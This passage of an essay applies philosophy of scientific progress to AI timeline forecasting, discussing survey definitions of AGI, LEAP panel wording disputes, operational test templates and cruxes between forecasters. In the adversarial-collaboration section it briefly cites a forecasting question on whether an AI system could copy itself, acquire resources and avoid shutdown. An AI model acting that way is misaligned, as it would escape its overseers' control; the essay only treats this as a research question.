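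On Niiniluoto's account, a series of wrong answers can be progress if each is closer to the truth than the last. Suppose AGI, on some fixed definition, arrives in 2035. Forecasters who had moved their best estimate from 2060 to 2040 would have got closer to the truth, although both dates were wrong. They could not have known this at the time, so Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress from estimated progress, which people calculate by averaging the error over the possible answers, weighted by probability. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to 2030 and a 30 per cent chance to 2050, an estimate of 2030 is on average 6 years out and an estimate of 2050 is 14 years out. This forecaster would see a move from 2050 to 2030 as progress, but the probabilities may be wrong. Changing the question would not, by itself, bring either estimate closer to the truth.

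Dellsén defines understanding as a reasonably accurate and complete grasp of what a phenomenon depends on. Between 2000 and 2009, margarine consumption and the divorce rate in Maine rose and fell together, but learning this fact does not improve a person's understanding of either one.

He also separates what constitutes progress from what promotes it. A new instrument may be valuable only because of the discoveries people later make with it. Dellsén defines promotion precisely in *Promoting Scientific Progress*. An event promotes progress to the extent that it makes the expected amount of progress higher than it would otherwise have been. The expected amount is the sum of the progress in each way science might develop, with each weighted by its probability.

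Whether taking up a new question promotes progress depends on what researchers would otherwise have done. Suppose a question has a 30 per cent chance of leading to 10 units of progress and otherwise leads nowhere, so its expected progress is 3 units. Taking it up promotes progress if the research group would otherwise have done routine work worth 2 units, but holds progress back if that work would have been worth 4.

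Dellsén uses bloodletting as a counterexample to Shan's account. Medieval doctors had a repeatable practice and a framework for raising and answering problems, including an explanation of why bloodletting cured most diseases, which it did not. Shan suggests that people can judge truth relative to a scientific perspective. Dellsén replies that the theories behind bloodletting are false in our own context, yet Shan would still have to count them as progress there. This objection is hard to answer because a fertile question can rest on a mistake. Raising fertile questions is therefore not sufficient for progress, and if Bird is right about X-rays, it is not necessary either.

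Shan is more convincing when he says that the other accounts pay too much attention to theories. Early geneticists learned how to define problems and design experiments, and it would be odd to leave that out of the history. But Dellsén can agree that these skills were valuable and still say that their value lay in what people found out by using them.

Sometimes, however, people discover something while improving a question. For instance, researchers learned from the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates how much a question's wording matters. That is knowledge even by Bird's standard, but it is knowledge about forecasts and does not show which of the two dates is closer to the truth.

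### From thinking machines to AI research

Early forecasters asked when machines would think or be intelligent, even though Alan Turing had dismissed the question "can machines think?" in 1950 as too meaningless to discuss. Donald Michie surveyed an audience about machine intelligence after a lecture in the early 1970s, and researchers have since run many larger surveys. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, judged that most past forecasts had not been very effective, perhaps because their targets were so vague.

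Chess offered a better measure of progress because players have numerical ratings, and forecasters could extend the trend. Two textbook authors did so and correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1997. But that computer could do almost nothing else, so a chess rating evidently did not measure general ability. Researchers then looked for quantities that applied to many kinds of AI. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured how much computing power, or compute, developers had used to train leading systems.

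That question also had a weakness, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted. A language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add compute, but nobody understood well what a given error rate implied for performance on real tasks. Scores on particular tasks often did not follow smooth curves. METR later used time horizons to measure ability in units of human work, but forecasters could not say how long a horizon would have to be to amount to full automation. Forecasters now also ask what share of AI research AI systems do and how much they speed it up.

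The history was less orderly than this, since people asked several of these questions at once and still run surveys about HLMI. But it resembles Shan's account, in which researchers refine a rough problem and then make it specific. In most cases, people asked a new question after someone discovered what the previous measure left out.

The newest question is also harder for outsiders to answer. Anyone can look up a chess rating, and researchers could estimate training compute from published papers, but outsiders need a company's permission to find out how much research AI does inside it. Dellsén holds that secret results are not scientific progress, because nobody outside can use them to understand anything. By that standard, METR's published conclusion has contributed to progress, but the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment has not yet done so.

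### What forecasters wanted to know in 2020

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked experts which questions the field should take up. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then respond again. Of the 32 people they invited, 15 answered the first questionnaire and 12 went on to rate the resulting list of questions for importance and feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters could skip questions, so each question got between 7 and 11 ratings.

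| Question put to the experts | Importance | Feasibility | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can forecasters best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 | Partly answered for short forecasts |
| How can forecasts inform decision-makers? | 4.54 | 3.34 | Open |
| Which targets matter for near-term decisions? | 4.48 | 3.83 | Several proposals, no agreement |
| Which performance metrics are relevant and most effective? | 4.26 | 3.54 | Partly answered; task length is a leading candidate |
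| How effective can long-term forecasting be? | 4.10 | 2.13 | Open |
| What impact does language processing have on AI capabilities? | 3.34 | 3.21 | Largely answered |

The order of the top three questions means little because so few people rated them. Eight people rated the importance of validating forecasts, and the standard error of their average rating was about 0.26, nearly twice the gap between first and third place. The text of the paper also calls validation the most feasible question, but aggregating and reporting metrics had the highest feasibility rating, at 4.31. The sample may have favoured validation as well, since five of the 15 respondents had published nothing on the topic and all five helped to develop forecasting platforms, whose users depend on checking forecasts. A copying error left one question, about which forecasting targets are most important, off the list, so nobody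 rated it.

Forecasters have done some of the validation, including the grading of *AI 2027* and Todd's comparison. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked the harder question of whether near-term progress can validate a long-term forecast before its target date. Nobody has shown that it can. The group defined long-term forecasts as those looking more than five years ahead, so the ones made in 2020 with the earliest target dates have only recently become checkable, and Cotra's median of about 2050 will not be checkable for decades.

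The most instructive result is the score for language processing, which was in the bottom quarter of the list for importance even though the field was already advancing quickly, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted at the time. Language models have since become the basis of most of the systems that today's forecasts cover. The raters tended to prefer general questions to specific ones, which may explain the low score, but the result still suggests that a panel's ranking is a poor reason to drop a question.

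### Fruitful questions and moved goalposts

Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell whether researchers who revise their views are learning or making excuses. He judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share core assumptions, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. In a passage that Shan quotes, he called a programme progressive as long as it "keeps predicting novel facts with some success". New predictions alone count only as theoretical progress, and some of them must also come true. In a degenerating programme, researchers keep adjusting the theory to fit facts they failed to predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos also held that a new theory should keep the unrefuted parts of the old one.

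Popper's test is similar, but the last section applied it to single excuses, whereas Lakatos looked at a whole series of revisions. His approach helps in assessing the complaint that people move the goalposts whenever AI succeeds. After 1997, some sceptics said that chess had never required general intelligence. Although this sounds like an excuse, it correctly implied that chess programs would be useless at most other tasks. The sceptics had replaced a poor question with a better one. A sceptic who says the same after every success, without naming anything that AI will still fail to do, is no longer making testable predictions, and neither is an enthusiast who keeps saying that AGI is two years away and redefines it each time.

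Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so one convenient change of question does not justify a final judgement on a forecaster. Some philosophers also trust novel predictions less than he did. Peter Vickers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that such predictions have historically been unreliable evidence. He would call a scientific claim future-proof only if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists agreed with it, and no AI timeline has close to that much support.

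### Four checks on a new question

For a single question, these accounts suggest four checks.

- An earlier result prompted the question. The people who propose it should be able to name the result and say what the old question missed.
- Its answer would change a forecast. They should say beforehand which way each possible answer would move their estimate, so that the question is a crux for at least one of them.
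- Somebody can answer it in time, meaning before the decision that the forecast is supposed to inform.
- The old forecast is still scored. Whoever made it records whether it came true under its original wording, even if everyone now thinks that the wording was poor.

The last check adapts Lakatos's condition that a new theory keep the unrefuted content of the old one. Kuhn observed that after a scientific revolution, some problems the old theory had solved no longer seem relevant. Philosophers call these "Kuhn-losses". Scientists are sometimes right to drop such problems. But forecasters who may drop any question they answered badly will end up with an excellent record, and scoring the old forecast takes very little effort, even for a dropped question.

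The question of how much AI speeds up AI research passes all four, with one reservation. Forecasters turned to it partly because of the problems with time horizons. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates within days of METR's report on Anthropic, and it would have had good reason to choose later dates if METR had found almost no speed-up. METR answered the question in eleven weeks, which is fast enough for most purposes. The old forecast stayed on the record even though it had badly underestimated the speed-up. The reservation is that only people with access to the company could answer the question, and they gave a wide range.

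A failing case might involve a forecaster who predicted in 2023 that AI would automate most office work by the end of 2026. As the deadline approaches, with most office workers still in their jobs, the forecaster says that the real question is whether AI *could* do the work if companies reorganised around it. The question is reasonable, since economists have good reasons to distinguish what a technology can do from how widely people use it, and the slow spread of AI might well prompt someone to ask it. So it arguably passes the first check.

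It fails the others. The forecaster has not said what would count as a negative answer, and can always reply that a company where AI does badly had not reorganised enough, so nobody can settle the matter by any particular date. The forecaster has also quietly dropped the 2023 prediction. To repair all this, the forecaster could record that prediction as wrong, name twenty companies that have agreed to reorganise, and state what share of their office tasks AI should be doing by the end of 2027 and how a lower figure would change the estimate.

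A question can pass every check and still rest on a false assumption. Medieval doctors could have asked which vein to open for a fever, predicted the results and recorded how often they were right, without comparing their patients with people who had not been bled. Similarly, AI forecasters might use a measure for years before finding out that it has little to do with useful work. The third check also favours questions about things that are quick and easy to measure, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that the indicators easiest to extrapolate are often far removed from any specific task.

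### A maturing field and the date of the milestone

Good questions can help unify a field. The forum post *Open Problems Create Paradigms* suggests that a list of open problems gives researchers shared standards, newcomers a place to start, and everyone a reason to compete. It also warns that the problems that bring the most status may not be the ones most worth solving. If Sarma and colleagues are right that AI forecasting is still pre-paradigmatic, agreement on which questions matter would be one sign that the field is maturing.

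Agreement that forecasters' questions have improved would be very weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasters ask better questions as more people join the field, more data become available and more old forecasts reach their target dates. All of that would probably happen whether the milestone were three years away or forty, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The likelihood ratio for the appearance of new questions may not be exactly 1, because some questions become worth asking only when AI reaches a certain level. For example, nobody tried to measure how much AI sped up AI research when it contributed almost nothing. But in this example, the size of the contribution is the evidence about the date, so a forecaster who has already taken the measured speed-up into account should not raise the estimate again because people have started to measure it.

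Better questions can also make the milestone look further away. Once forecasters separated when a capability arrives from when it spreads through the economy, some had a new reason to expect that society would be transformed decades after the necessary machines were built.

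## Defining the milestone so that evidence can bear on it

Forecasters who separate the arrival of a capability from its spread still have to say which observations would show that AI has reached the milestone, and who would check. Small differences in these choices can move a forecast by decades.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: capability, deployment and social transformation. A capability exists as soon as one system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment requires widely used products or ways of working, and social transformation requires measurable effects on, for example, productivity, employment or national security. AGI and HLMI belong to the first stage, and transformative AI belongs to the third.

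Evidence that AI has reached one stage is only weak evidence about the next, because each stage has its own obstacles. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that AI able to do most office work will exist by 2032. If it does, the forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that companies will use it widely by 2036, and if they do, a 50 per cent chance that it will have transformed the economy by 2040. The chance of all three is 15 per cent. If a company proves that it has such a system, the first figure becomes 100 per cent, but the chance of transformation by 2040 rises only to 25 per cent. To raise that estimate further, the forecaster would need evidence about the later steps, such as how quickly companies reorganise around the system. Slow adoption doesn't show that the capability is missing, since a developer may hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons.

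The stages may follow one another faster than they did with electricity, because developers can distribute software almost instantly and capable AI might help companies adopt it. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory.

Forecasters often take transformative AI to mean AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. An economy that had been growing by 3 per cent a year would then grow by 30 per cent, doubling in size in under three years. Statisticians could check whether this had happened, but AI might also transform politics or war without much effect on the growth figures.

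Which stage to forecast depends on the decision. Safety measures have to respond to the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it. Education and labour policy can usually wait for signs of the third. In war games held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Four operational definitions

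OpenAI's charter describes AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. AI might do 60 per cent of the tasks on a list while the remaining tasks, still done by people, accounted for 70 per cent of the wages. An operational definition has to settle such questions by specifying which observations would count as meeting it.

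The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition used for the institute's LEAP panel, and this definition settles several questions about what counts as reaching the milestone. It requires a commercially available AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise as workers get help from AI.

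The word "every" makes this definition very demanding. If AI could do 99 per cent of the tasks in all these occupations except one, and 85 per cent in that one, it would not be AGI. But AI could also meet the definition without replacing many people. Employers might need staff for the remaining tenth of the tasks, and few would pay five times the cost of a human unless speed mattered a great deal. A system that its developer kept for internal use would not count, so the definition would exclude the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project forecasts. Nobody will be able to test the professionals of 2025 in 2045, so somebody has to record their performance while it is still possible. A footnote to the same article also describes the milestone as AI that beats "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher but vaguer standard than the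 90th percentile.

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses bundles of tests to define AGI. Its stronger AGI question calls for a single system that can use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on benchmarks of expert knowledge and programming, and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions. A platform has to ask about something it can verify, which narrows the target and probably makes the forecast dates earlier. A system might pass every test and still be unable to run a project for six months. The robot requirement could instead make the dates too late, because AI that had taken over most office work would not count until it could also build the car.

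In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. According to Sarma and colleagues, the proposal takes ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, from a well-tested theory of human intelligence and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. Systems at that time had serious weaknesses in long-term memory, which a single percentage can hide. If the ten domains count equally, a system with full marks in nine and none in long-term memory scores 90 per cent, yet it could not do a job that required it to remember last week's decisions.

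In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that earlier efforts, including Hendrycks's, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They propose measuring ten faculties, ranging from perception and memory to social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They would give the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system's profile would show what share of these adults it beats in each faculty, so a weakness in one would stay visible.

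Such profiles are easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample, but this is true only of each faculty separately. If people's abilities in the ten were unrelated, such a system might beat only about one person in a thousand in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but probably well under half. The framework also has no pass mark for AGI, so a forecaster using it would have to choose one. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed, a system's willingness to take risks, and the completion of whole pieces of work, and they recommend testing these separately.

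### The gap between tasks and occupations

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its latest survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). The gap between the two dates was 56 years, down from 69 in the 2023 survey.

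In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call the 2023 gap surprising because an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues also misquote the definition of HLMI, using an older survey's easier definition of the same term, which refers to "most human professions" and a "typical human".

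Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possible causes. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than logic suggests. They might think, for instance, that machines could do each thing a head teacher does without being able to run a school. The surveyors also introduced the questions differently. Before the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question, they asked people to assume no major disruption to science. Before the FAOL question, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

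The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was present in the raw answers, before anyone fitted a curve, so statistical processing is not its main cause. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, set out those answers for 2023. When the surveyors asked for the number of years until a 50 per cent chance, the median answer was 20 for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. When they asked for the chance within 20 years, the medians were 30 per cent and 2 per cent. Opinion about FAOL was also polarised, with one large cluster of fitted probabilities for 2100 near zero and another near certainty, so a single date in the middle describes few of the respondents.

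Adamczewski would combine the two questions into one estimate. With some other changes of method, this gives a 50 per cent chance by 2073. He found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, and a single figure would stop them from choosing the one they prefer. That is a fair reason to combine the questions if both describe the same event. If respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either, and it seems safer to print both dates with the wording of each question.

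Forecasts can also differ a great deal under a single definition. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and their answers implied a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 34 years.

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived under a looser definition. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk") reports that 22.3 per cent said it already existed. The sample is small, and the respondents may differ from LEAP's experts in more than the definition they were given. Still,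 to defend the same answer under LEAP's wording, they would have to show that AI beats top professionals in every office occupation.

### Thresholds, panels and proxies

A forecasting question also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for later judging it true or false. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as a score on a named test. Anyone can apply it, so nobody has to trust a judge. But developers may train their systems for the test, or the test may turn out to measure something else. A panel of judges can account for such problems and assess things that no test covers. But its members may vote wrongly on whether AI meets the definition, and most of them will have been replaced by 2050.

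A proxy is something measurable that forecasters use in place of the milestone. LEAP's panellists, for example, also forecast when AI would reach an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by METR. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Proxies give quick feedback. The experts expected the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and before the survey closed METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But this result is about software, and applying it to accountants' work requires a further argument. Some people propose a cruder proxy, the amount of computing power used in training. Regulators could observe it fairly easily, but the same amount can produce systems of very different ability.

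### The dispute over LEAP's wording

Panel votes can also confuse the people who report them. In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent. In November the institute published this forecast share of the vote as a 23 per cent chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

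Within days, a contributor to an online forum objected that panellists had forecast which of three scenarios would come closest to reality, and that the closest scenario need not come true. The difference mattered because even the slow scenario was ambitious, with AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. A panellist who expected less than that could only choose "slow". One of the report's authors agreed to add the words about the best match but defended using only three scenarios, saying that more would have made the survey longer and the answers worse.

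The contributor then noticed the more serious problem that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist might answer "30 per cent" because they are nearly certain that three in ten colleagues will choose the rapid description, or because they see a 30 per cent chance that all of them will. If an answer of 23 per cent is the average share that a panellist expects, the probability that most of the panel chooses "rapid" could be anything from zero to almost 46 per cent. At the upper end, the panellist thinks that either just over half will choose it or nobody will. The wording also didn't make clear that panellists should give an average. Someone who gave a 51 per cent chance to an unmistakable leap in AI, and otherwise expected no progress, could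 reasonably have answered either 51, the average share, or 100, the most likely share.

The author at first defended the figures as probabilities. The institute had used intersubjective resolution, a method that scores forecasters on how well they predict a group's later judgement. It lets researchers reward accuracy when no outside fact will settle a question. That is a good reason to ask forecasters how the panel will vote, but a predicted vote share is still not the probability of an event.

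The contributor asked for second opinions, and a pseudonymous blogger who agreed with the objection helped persuade the institute. By 2 December 2025 it had corrected both the report and the forum announcement. Both now state that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The numbers stayed the same, but the new wording makes clear that they are not the experts' own probabilities of rapid progress.

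In its 2026 question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided the earlier mistake by asking directly for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80 per cent, and gave 2050 as the median date *if* it happens. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and about 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall 50 per cent date lies between those years. The calculation is rough, because the two medians may come from different people, but it shows that "AGI by 2050" overstates what the experts said.

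### Precise criteria and the thing people care about

A common objection to all such definitions is that they replace the important question, whether AI will change people's lives, with an easier one, such as when it will pass a test. Chess ratings turned out to be such a substitute, and Metaculus's criteria may be another. LEAP's definition probably has the opposite fault of being too demanding, because AI could change most people's working lives long before it mastered every office occupation.

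A vague question does not solve the problem, because each forecaster still has some event in mind and readers can't see which. It is better to keep the precise question and estimate how well it matches the important one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will pass a certain test by 2031. The forecaster also gives a 40 per cent chance that AI could take over most office work if it passes, and a 5 per cent chance if it fails. The overall chance that AI could take over most office work is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 30 per cent. A reader who took 70 per cent as the answer to the important question would greatly overestimate it. The 40 and 5 per cent figures are judgements, but stating them lets others dispute them.

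Researchers can already specify much of such a test. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. But success means "minimally sufficient" quality, and the sample includes only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so a 97 per cent success rate would fall well short of LEAP's AGI.

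The template below uses O\*NET for a stricter question: will an AI system that can do most computer-based work be on sale before 2031? The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Filled-in wording |
|---|---|
| System | One AI system that any US company can buy, with the tools its developer supplies. No person helps it during a task. |
| Task population | 1,000 tasks that people can do entirely at a computer: 50 drawn at random from each of 20 groups of occupations in O\*NET. At least a fifth take a person a week or more. The organisers keep the materials secret until the test. |
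| Human comparison | Professionals with at least five years' experience, who do the same tasks in 2027 without generative AI. |
| Cost limit | Running the system, including failed attempts, costs no more than the professional's pay for the task. |
| Success rate | Experts who do not know which work is whose rate the system's work at least as good as the professional's on 80 per cent of all tasks, and on 70 per cent in every group. |
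| Date | The system goes on sale before 1 January 2031, and the organisers finish the test by 31 December 2031. |
| Judge | Three auditors, named in advance, with no financial ties to AI developers. A majority decides. If nobody runs the test, the question is void. |

The pass mark is lower for single groups to allow for chance. Suppose a system's true success rate is 85 per cent in all 20 groups. If it needed 75 per cent in every group, it would have a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one through bad luck with the 50 tasks. With a mark of 70 per cent, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. Any definition that requires success in "every" occupation has this problem when the test uses a sample of tasks.

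Passing the test would show that the first stage had been reached, with a product on sale, but not how many companies had bought it. The test also leaves out physical work and jobs in which customers want to deal with a person. The rule for voiding the question matters because a test with professionals, experts and week-long tasks would be expensive, and it's possible that nobody would pay for it. If the judges answered "no" in that case, forecasters who expected slow progress would be scored as correct without a test.

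## Finding questions that can be answered before the milestone

With a precise definition, forecasters can recognise the milestone when it arrives, but they may wait decades to learn who was right, and most decisions about AI must be made sooner. Forecasters therefore look for cruxes, which are questions that can be answered earlier and whose answers bear on the milestone forecast. Some cruxes change one person's forecast, and some narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. A question that changes both people's forecasts often does not narrow the gap between them.

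### Ann, Ben and a shared question

Suppose Ann gives the milestone a 60 per cent chance by some date and Ben gives it 10 per cent. They find a yes-or-no question that will have an answer within two years. Each writes down how likely they think a yes is, and what chance they would give the milestone after a yes and after a no.

| | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone, before the answer | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
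| Chance of a yes | 50% | 20% | |
| Milestone, after a yes | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Milestone, after a no | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

They should first check that their figures are consistent. A person's forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is. For Ann this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and for Ben 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1, so both pass. Someone would fail if they took fast progress as a sign that AGI is near and slow progress as a sign that companies are hiding their best systems, because either answer would raise their forecast.

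A yes raises both forecasts by 20 points and leaves Ann and Ben 50 points apart, as before, even though its likelihood ratio is higher for Ben (about 3.9) than for Ann (about 2.7). A no narrows the gap to 35 points. Ann thinks the two answers are equally likely, so she expects an average gap of 42.5 points. Ben thinks a no is more likely, so he expects an average gap of 38. Both would learn something from the answer, but most of their disagreement would remain.

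Ann and Ben would still disagree because they differ mainly over what the answer to the crux implies for the milestone. If Ben adopted Ann's 50 per cent for the crux and changed nothing else, his forecast for the milestone would rise only to 17.5 per cent.

Two people can expect a question to narrow the gap between their forecasts, on average, only if they now disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose that Ben, like Ann, had given the crux 50 per cent, with 15 per cent for the milestone after a yes and 5 per cent after a no. His overall forecast would still be 10 per cent. The gap between him and Ann would be 65 points after a yes and 35 after a no. Although a no would bring them closer, the average gap would be 50 points, the same as before the question was answered.

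### Conditional trees and an adversarial collaboration

Ann and Ben could next ask why, if the answer is yes, she gives the milestone an 80 per cent chance and he gives it only 30. They would look for another question to ask in that case, then do the same for a no. The result is a conditional tree, in which each branch is a possible answer with its own forecast.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested this method on the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which earlier events would most change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the risk under each possible answer. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, meaning how much they expected its answer to improve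 the long-range forecast. Interview-based questions with an answer by 2030 scored, on average, nine times as high as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This is a good result for the interviews, but the panel of eight was small, and the questions' absolute value of information may still be low.

The institute's other experiment was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a test that both sides accept. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Both groups read and debated each other's arguments, then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would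 change their forecasts most.

Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' figures implied that the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

Part of the explanation is that the sceptics' forecast was so low to begin with. If some answer multiplied their odds by ten, which would be strong evidence by most standards, their forecast would rise from 0.12 to about 1.2 per cent, and the gap would barely change. A single question could bring the groups together only by making the worried group much less worried. The groups were also closer when asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance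 that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was apparently about how soon things might go wrong and how badly, and events before 2030 provide little evidence about what might happen much later.

Forecasts of AI's arrival should converge more easily than forecasts of extinction, because fewer people give the milestone a probability near zero and more of the relevant evidence appears early. But one good question is still unlikely to end the argument, given the 5 per cent figure.

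### Three cruxes behind the dates

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about AGI's arrival to three questions: whether scaling is enough, how quickly AI will improve once it does AI research, and how quickly its abilities will spread through the economy.

Scaling means giving today's kind of AI more computing power and more data. Its supporters point out that models have improved predictably as developers increased compute by several orders of magnitude. Critics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reply that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Developers may also use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Higher benchmark scores won't settle the dispute, because both camps expect them. Sarma and colleagues would instead check whether models that cost 10 billion dollars or more to train do better on unfamiliar problems, on reasoning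 about cause and effect, and on long tasks with many steps. If the models remain unreliable at these despite far more compute, the critics' case becomes stronger. But researchers have no agreed test for distinguishing real generalisation from skilful recombination of training data, so the camps might accept the same result and dispute what it means.

Some critics hold the stronger view that current AI could not even invent the approach that would replace it. If they are wrong, and AI systems can find a better architecture themselves, scaling only has to produce a capable AI researcher, and it no longer matters much whether scaling alone would have led to AGI.

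Forecasters disagree about whether a small speed-up in AI research will lead to a larger one. On the gradual view, which Paul Christiano set out in 2018, AI will accelerate its own development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and outsiders will see each stage. Others expect a feedback loop to compress years of progress into months inside a few companies. A third group expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

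Sarma and colleagues would track the share of leading AI research that AI systems do, but they note that developers may need more automation just to keep up the present pace as discoveries get harder. A rising share is therefore weaker evidence than a rising pace. METR's estimate that development at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as before is more useful because it concerns the pace, but a doubling fits both the gradual view and the view that a feedback loop is starting. The next few estimates should separate the two views better. Bottlenecks will look likely if the speed-up stays near twofold while AI takes over more of the work, but not if it soon reaches fivefold or tenfold.

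Sarma and colleagues doubt that the question about AI's spread through the economy can be settled step by step. People have taken up AI tools unusually fast, but researchers who tracked Danish workers up to early 2024 found hardly any effect on the labour market. People who expect slow change regard this as confirmation, while those who expect fast change can explain it by the "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years on training and reorganisation before a new technology raises their output. Users' own reports are also unreliable. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to measure output directly.

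Revenue is similarly ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz records in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Patel and Christiano discussed why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. Slower growth could mean that customers are finding less use for AI than its developers hoped, or that companies are keeping scarce computing power for their own research.

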